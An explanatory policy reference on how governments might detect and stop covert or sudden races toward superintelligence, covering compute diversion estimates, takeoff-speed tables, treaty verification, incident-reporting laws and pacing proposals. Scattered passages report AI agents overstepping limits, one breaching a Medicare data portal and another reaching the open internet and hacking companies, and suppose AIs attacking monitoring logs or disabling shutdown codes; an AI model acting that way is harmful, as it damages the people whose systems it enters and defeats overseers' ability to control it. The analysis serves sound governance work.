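| 98.5% | Existing chips that the two governments could trace, by Alexander's account |
| About 1% | The most that either side might still be hiding after the first year, in the main scenario |
| 0.1–1.4% | Share of world AI computing that China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence (80% range) |
| 1.5 million H100-equivalents | The median for the same diversion |
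| 500,000 H100-equivalents | The covert project in the story |

Alexander's hidden 1.5% is easy to confuse with the median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the median is roughly 0.75% of the total, and 1.5% would be twice as many chips. The scenario's covert project is a third of the median size.

China might divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents before the United States had unambiguous evidence, but a first usable sign, such as a missing shipment, could come much earlier. The median is an estimate of what China could acquire, and it does not account for the chance that somebody finds the chips afterwards.

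Real smuggling suggests that the supplement's range could be too low. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock at the time, more than twice the top of the supplement's range. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of the median. The comparison is not exact, because a smuggled chip may sit in an ordinary data centre where treaty inspectors would find it. But it suggests that the supplement's range depends heavily on the assumption of competent American enforcement.

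Hiding the chips in one place would be harder than acquiring them. In the story, China builds its project under a hydroelectric power station, which would supply electricity without the public grid. Koopmanschap and Barten thought even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, and this site holds five times as many. Spreading 1.5 million across sites below the satellite detection limit of about 10,000 each would take at least 150 sites, each with staff who might talk.

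### How fast a hidden project could go

The plan relies less on finding every hidden chip than on hidden projects being slow. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing makes takeoff six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. In a discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a comment on the team's behalf says that a covert project would have about 30 times less computing than the leading laboratories had before the deal. If the tenfold relation holds at other scales,

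slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 14

so a takeoff that would have lasted a year at a leading laboratory would last about 14 years in hiding. That fits Alexander's report that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The same comment gives a chance of around 10% that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. A project could fail to get there because it was found or because it was too slow, so the figure is only partly an estimate of detection. If the 10% were purely the chance of staying hidden for the eleven years from 2029 to 2040, and a project had the same chance of discovery in each month it remained hidden, the mean detection delay would be 11/ln 10, or about 4.8 years. The last column below combines that delay with a six-week response. The calculation is this reference's own.

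| Takeoff at a leading laboratory | In hiding, if a tenfold cut slows it 3.5 times | If 6 times | If 8 times | Chance of stopping the middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 years | 14 years | 22 years | 95% |
| 3 months | 1.6 years | 3.5 years | 5.4 years | 51% |
| 1 month | 6 months | 14 months | 22 months | 20% |

A detection system that takes nearly five years on average to find a project is good enough in the first row of the table but poor in the last. Kokotajlo argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that anyone who believes a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big laboratories to do it in a few months, and should be even more alarmed about them. Fast takeoffs make covert projects more dangerous, but having no agreement at all would be more dangerous still.

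These estimates assume that progress will keep requiring a lot of computing power. One reader objected that a covert project might find a brain-like design that needed far less. The team replied that such breakthroughs have been rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. That record is a reasonable basis for doubt, though AIs doing research might search for such designs much faster than people did. The team also says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

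### Davidson's objection: the lawful chips

The team thought a covert success was much less likely than a failure of the agreement itself. It estimated about a 50% chance that the agreement would dissolve or seriously degrade by 2040. Agreements of this kind have often broken down in wargames too.

Plan A holds back software but lets the number of chips grow, because large models built with simpler methods should be easier to make safe. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson calculates that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. He objects that a state that broke the deal could redirect its lawful share of that computing power and adopt every published technique the deal had banned, without building or smuggling anything.

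He assumes each tenfold increase in chips makes takeoff five times faster. On that assumption, a takeoff that would last a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The table also gives the AI Futures Project's own range for the effect of chips.

| Effect of ten times the chips | One-year takeoff with 100 times the chips | With 10,000 times the chips |
|---|---|---|
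| 3.5 times faster | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 times faster (Davidson) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times faster | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times faster | 6 days | 2 hours |

The group assumes that AI progress depends heavily on chips, so it expects covert projects to be slow and projects that redirect lawful chips to be fast. If chips matter less than the group thinks, the lawful stock is less dangerous, but a covert project is more dangerous.

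The figures in the last column are hard to believe. A reader replying to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result, take a fixed time however many chips are available. Compressing a year into a day would require avoiding almost all such delays at once. The two-week figure is easier to defend and is not far from Kokotajlo's own rough estimate that a state one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only one month away in 2033.

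Even a month is shorter than the six-week response used in the earlier examples. If takeoff lasted two weeks, a government that could respond in one week would need a mean detection delay of about three days to have a 90% chance of success. A one-week response would also be faster than the response to the Cuban missile crisis, which took 13 days.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". New American data centres would be built in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them or force their destruction without attacking the owner's homeland. Their chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. If one side cheated, the other could remove most of the computing power added since the deal.

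Davidson doubts that this would work in time. Cheats could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring. They could copy their model elsewhere before losing the data centre, fly in troops to defend it, or secretly disable the shutdown codes. He is most worried that leaders would not give the order, and a few days of hesitation could be enough for the cheat to win. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear first strike, but here it could deter a government from punishing the cheat, because that government would expect to lose its own data centres in return. China would also lose ground to the United States in the exchange. Under the plan's 2040 allocation it has more than half as much computing as the United States, but it would have only a tenth as much if both sides were left with the reserves they held before the deal.

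Plan A has a fairly strong reply on detection. Kokotajlo rejects monthly inspections because a company could do what it liked between visits. Research data centres would instead publish logs of their activity as it happened, for rival companies and governments to read. If nobody could falsify the logs, the first sign of a dash might come within hours. Davidson doubts that the logs would be that secure, because AIs could attack the monitoring.

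Their reply on the decision seems weaker. Kokotajlo wants destruction to be costly so that no government threatens it over something like a tariff. But a cost high enough to prevent frivolous use also gives leaders a reason to hesitate in a real emergency. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how governments would see each other's computing but contains no decision procedures. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* likewise praises the plan's treatment of things inspectors can count, but finds it weak on how people would act on the evidence.

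Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to destroy a cheat's data centres without waiting for human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could start the destruction before anyone checked it. His main alternative is to freeze chip production first and let software advance slowly. He concedes that better software leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do, which is one reason the group chose to let chips grow. The AI Futures Project lists a version that limits chips among ideas worth studying, and says it would be easier to enforce.

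### Guesses about speed, and none about detection

Eli Lifland has estimated how long takeoff would last under several policies, each starting in early 2029. He measures it from the automation of coding to an AI capable of taking over. Hamamoto reports Lifland's medians as about one year in an all-out race, a year and a half with domestic regulation alone, and six years under Plan A. If the United States sabotaged Chinese projects to gain time for safety work, takeoff would last about two years with cyberattacks and three with physical attacks. So Lifland, like Abecassis, expects sabotage to gain time but not to end the contest. He describes himself as "very much not confident" in the exact figures.

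The median is one year, but progress would be much faster at the end of that year than at the start. In the scenario's race branch, AI research runs at five times its 2026 speed when AI automates coding in early 2030. It reaches 25 times by the middle of the year, 250 times or more late in the year, and 10,000 times when superintelligence arrives in early 2031. A rival that took six months to notice and six weeks to respond would act some time after research had reached 25 times its 2026 speed. By then, each week of delay would let the leader make at least five times as much progress as a week of delay at the start.

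Nobody seems to have surveyed experts on how long a government would take to detect a dash. Delaney's estimates, mentioned earlier, come closest, but they concern whether China would act against an American project, not how soon. A single question about "detection time" would produce a fairly meaningless average, because a new campus may be visible years in advance while a dash on existing chips may never be visible. It would be more useful to ask how likely a usable sign is within one, three and six months for each kind of dash.

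### Whose clock is running

An exercise fits months of events into a few hours, so its designers have to decide how much time passes between moves. If each turn stands for three months, a team that sees a warning sign in one turn and acts in the next has a response time of three months, whether its members argued for five minutes or an hour. Such an exercise would not distinguish a government that needs six weeks to respond from one that needs eleven.

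Players also know roughly why they were invited. In a game about an AI race, they can assume that the race is on, whereas a government analyst might see a hundred suspicious patterns for every real dash. Players therefore get little practice at dismissing false alarms, and they never have to repair their credibility after raising one, as Israel's chief of staff had to in 1973. They face no consequences for a wrong decision, which probably makes them quicker and bolder than the officials they are playing.

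Scenarios have a similar limit. Alexander explains that the writers of Plan A had the American government make only good choices, while other countries behave naturally. The year between the president's proposal and a working inspection system therefore reflects a hope about American competence. The scenario can show that the steps fit together if everyone acts quickly, but not how long they would take in practice.

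Writing out the steps is still useful, because a short policy paper can skip the difficult ones. The authors argue that most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed story in which they succeed. In one of their alternative branches, the president spends a year seeking agreement on regulation. The talks fail because China insists on checking compliance for itself and the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors. A real negotiation could stall at the same point, and writing the scenario can reveal the problem before talks begin.

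Exercises are good at exposing this kind of confusion. A team may find that nobody knows who can order a cyberattack, or that two agencies each expected the other to judge the evidence. To measure delay as well, a government could run an unannounced drill. Its analysts would receive realistic reports scattered over a year of normal work, most of them unrelated to a dash, and the organisers would count the days from the first genuine sign of the simulated dash to a recommendation. This would measure the assessment step fairly well, but not how long leaders would hesitate when facing a real rival with nuclear weapons.

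## Rules and proposals that would lengthen the warning

A government can try to shorten its delays in detecting and responding to a dash, and rules can also make the dash take longer. The government in the earlier examples, with a mean detection delay of six months and a six-week response, stops a three-month dash 22% of the time. Taking a month off the mean detection delay raises that to 26%. Taking a month off the response, or adding a month to the dash, raises it to 34%. Detection still offers the largest gains, because registration and inspection could cut the delay from months to days, while the response can be shortened by six weeks at most.

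### Earlier detection

The most detailed proposal for earlier detection is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely. Any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

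The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft would also restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and methods for training across unmonitored sites.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training, because a small cluster takes a long time to complete a large training run. For each cluster size, the table lists the time needed for a run of 10²⁴ operations and the date by which Scher and colleagues would have authorities monitoring clusters of that size.

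| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Monitoring begins by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last row is well outside the treaty's 120 days, so the smallest clusters could stay unregistered for much longer than the rule allows. Continued research would also shorten the two years. If algorithms kept getting three times as efficient each year, 16 hidden chips could match today's two-year run in eight months a year from now, and in under three months two years from now.

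Restricting research could lengthen the warning, although much of this research uses too few chips for anyone to detect. Scher guesses that making it illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain would take at least ten years instead of one. But the guess depends on people and companies fearing punishment, and the threat of prison would not deter an AI system that had taken over the research.

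A red line at hardware gives more time than one at automated research because the violation comes at an early, slow step. A state planning a secret dash would first have to collect and hide chips, and other governments could act on that. Abecassis thought that waiting for the research would leave too little time. In the earlier example, counting a year of preparation as part of the dash raised the chance of stopping a three-month recursion from 22% to 89%. Governments would also not have to prove what a forbidden run was for, because under the draft, unauthorised development beyond the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

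A state could also dash openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. Other governments would know at once, but a response that took six weeks would come too late to stop a one-month dash. Scrapping existing chips and the factories that make them would prevent this, since a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose not to propose this because the world would lose the use of AI it already has.

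Their draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up AI research much. That focus may be out of date, because a year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. Inspectors would now have to check what existing models were doing as well as whether anyone was training a new one, and they acknowledge in the draft that this is much harder.

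Monitoring declared sites has good precedent. The IAEA uses about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. There is less precedent for hidden sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this power.

Human sources are probably the quickest way to shorten the detection delay. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work would need little preparation, whereas a state could probably get around chip-based checks until engineers had improved them. Paying informants may help. The US securities regulator offers them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It is less clear how many people would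 inform on a secret state project, because they would risk far more than their jobs.

A hardware red line would have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might leak secrets. Governments could also abuse their new powers to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using current models and that their draft treaty exempts specialised systems such as medical tools and self-driving cars. They also think an unrestricted race would concentrate power more dangerously than the treaty would. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies accepting the drawbacks, but a government that put the risk far lower would have little reason to agree. By their own account, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign in mid-2025.

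### Faster assessment

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's November 2026 article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Reporting deadlines are meant to shorten the time before officials learn of an event and can begin to assess it.

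Two American states have set much shorter deadlines, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours.

Suppose a 90-day dash causes a reportable incident on day 30, and the report goes straight to a government that needs six weeks to respond. A report after 72 hours leaves 57 days, and one after 15 days leaves 45, only three more than the government needs. With a delay as long as Australia's, the report would arrive after the dash had ended.

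The deadlines apply only to events the laws cover. IFP, an American policy institute that studies science and technology, points to another OpenAI incident, in which a model in internal use reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Neither state law would have required the company to disclose it. A well-run dash might cause no incident to report.

Two bills in Congress would require reports closer to what an outside observer would want to know. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and say whether their internal use of a model was involved. They would also have to report regularly and confidentially on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would require a report when an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could materially speed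 up or automate AI research. Such a report could be an early sign of an intelligence recursion even if nothing had gone wrong.

Under all these rules, the information goes to the developer's own government, not to rival governments. The rules could still prevent a dash by a private company, since its government might step in. If the government itself wanted the dash, it could use the same reports to identify which company to take over. A rival would benefit only if the government shared the reports or failed to keep them secret.

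IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies bring their specialists in Chinese technology into one joint organisation and give analysts access to all the raw intelligence on the subject. An analyst who could see an intercepted message and an informant's report side by side might recognise a dash sooner. Grabo's view of why warnings fail supports the proposal, but Betts's doubts about reorganisation also apply to it.

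The draft treaty would directly speed up governments' assessment of suspected violations. A state accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation was unconvincing, the treaty's executive council could call an inspection, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council decided immediately, inspectors could enter about six days after the complaint.

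The council might not reach a decision, because it would begin with the United States and China as its only members and an inspection would need the consent of both. Either could therefore block a search of its own territory. However, nuclear inspectors can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of cheating, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a refusal could be treated the same way under an AI agreement.

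### Faster decisions

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. It is unclear from these accounts who would answer a message on the incident channel, how quickly, or whether anyone has used it.

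A working channel would let a government ask about a worrying sign before its leaders began debating sabotage. An honest answer could end a false alarm within a day. A state that was dashing would lie or stall, so an answer is much more useful if the other side can check it. IFP proposes using the dialogue to prepare verification methods and joint guidelines for periods of rapid AI progress. Scher and colleagues suggest that both countries announce their largest training runs in advance, which would make those runs less likely to start a crisis and make any unannounced run a clearer warning.

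Leaders can also settle part of the decision beforehand. IFP recommends "if-then" commitments, in which a certain level of AI ability or risk triggers a response chosen in advance, such as moving computing power from AI research to safety work. IFP does not expect anyone to follow the plan exactly, and thinks the main benefit would come from government and industry working through it together. The Cuban crisis supports this. Kennedy could choose within six days partly because his forces had spent two months preparing.

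The draft treaty would also let a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project sabotage it, seize its chips or attack its data centres without waiting for the council, which would review the action afterwards. Other members would promise in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. To discourage abuse, the attacker would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. These provisions could save weeks of diplomacy when the target is a small state, but neither China nor the United States seems likely to honour the promise if the other bombed its data centres.

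An automatic response would remove the decision. The table compares a government that needs six weeks to respond with an automatic system that takes effect three days after the first sign. The figures are illustrative and assume that the response always works.

| Mean detection delay | Dash length | Stopped with a six-week response | Stopped with a three-day automatic response |
|---|---|---|---|
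| Six months | 3 months | 22% | 38% |
| Six months | 1 month | 0% | 14% |
| One week | 3 months | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| One week | 1 month | 0% | 98% |

Automation makes a decisive difference only in the last row, where detection is fast and the dash is shorter than the government's ordinary response. When detection is slow, most dashes finish before they are detected.

An automatic system saves time by skipping the stage at which somebody might notice a mistake. If a detector raises a false alarm in 1% of quarters, the system has about a one-in-three chance of acting on at least one false alarm within ten years. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to 4%, which is still worrying if the response is a missile strike.

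Governments could limit the damage from false alarms by automating only steps that they can reverse. Under the draft treaty, for example, if inspectors can't confirm what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch the chips off until they can. The expiring codes in *AI 2040: Plan A* would have a similar effect. A false alarm would then interrupt a service for a few days, and leaders could still decide for themselves whether to order sabotage. Davidson's objection to those codes also applies to the treaty's rule, since a state determined to dash would try to disable the off switch first.

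### A slower dash

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced two measures to slow its own work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that one was to put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the delay at six weeks or more in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He says that no incident caused the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

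The second measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making later models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei also proposes a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers, and a government agency could extend it.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate, from the AI Futures Project's model, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

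The two figures differ because Anthropic is delaying one large training run while its research continues. Its staff and AI systems can keep improving its existing models and finding better methods to use in the run when it starts. By Lifland's figures, each day without pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by about an hour and a half.

A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model in the self-improvement loop. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table combines its results with Lifland's medians, which assume that the developer keeps up the waiting period throughout takeoff.

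| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (60-day wait only) |

During a 14-day waiting period, research continues with the previous model. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the older model does half the work the new one would have done in that time, so the developer loses seven days. Five such models would delay it by five weeks. If each model sped up research by only 10%, the developer would lose little more than a day per model.

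If all 37 days fell within a three-month dash, the chance of stopping it would rise from 22% to 36%, and an extra 126 days would raise it to 61%. The six-week training delay would hardly change the odds. It also comes before any dash has begun, so it mainly gives other governments a little more time to prepare.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that a runaway recursion would take six more generations of Claude, so the waiting periods would total 84 days at most. A more basic problem is that a state in a hurry would ignore a voluntary wait. Even a legally required wait would give other governments more warning only if they could tell that the developer was complying, which would probably require access to the company's internal records.

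Competitors might also use the pause to catch up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues in reply that a slower American frontier would leave China less to steal or copy by distillation. That argument is convincing if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, but much less so if they make most of their progress themselves. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools to slow the whole field do not yet exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

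Developers disagree about what a shared limit should measure. Pachocki, of OpenAI, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, another way of expressing pre-training loss, until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, although developers could game it. Pachocki acknowledges that loss also doesn't measure progress made after pre-training.

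Lifland would rather cap the computing that developers may use for AI research. A cap would slow experiments as well as the final training run, so it should lengthen a dash more than a pause in pre-training would. It would also leave more chips serving customers. A state that broke the rule could move those chips back to research, as in Dean and Larsen's example of a developer that multiplied its research computing by three and a half. Other governments would therefore need meters or inspectors in the data centres before the cap gave them much protection.
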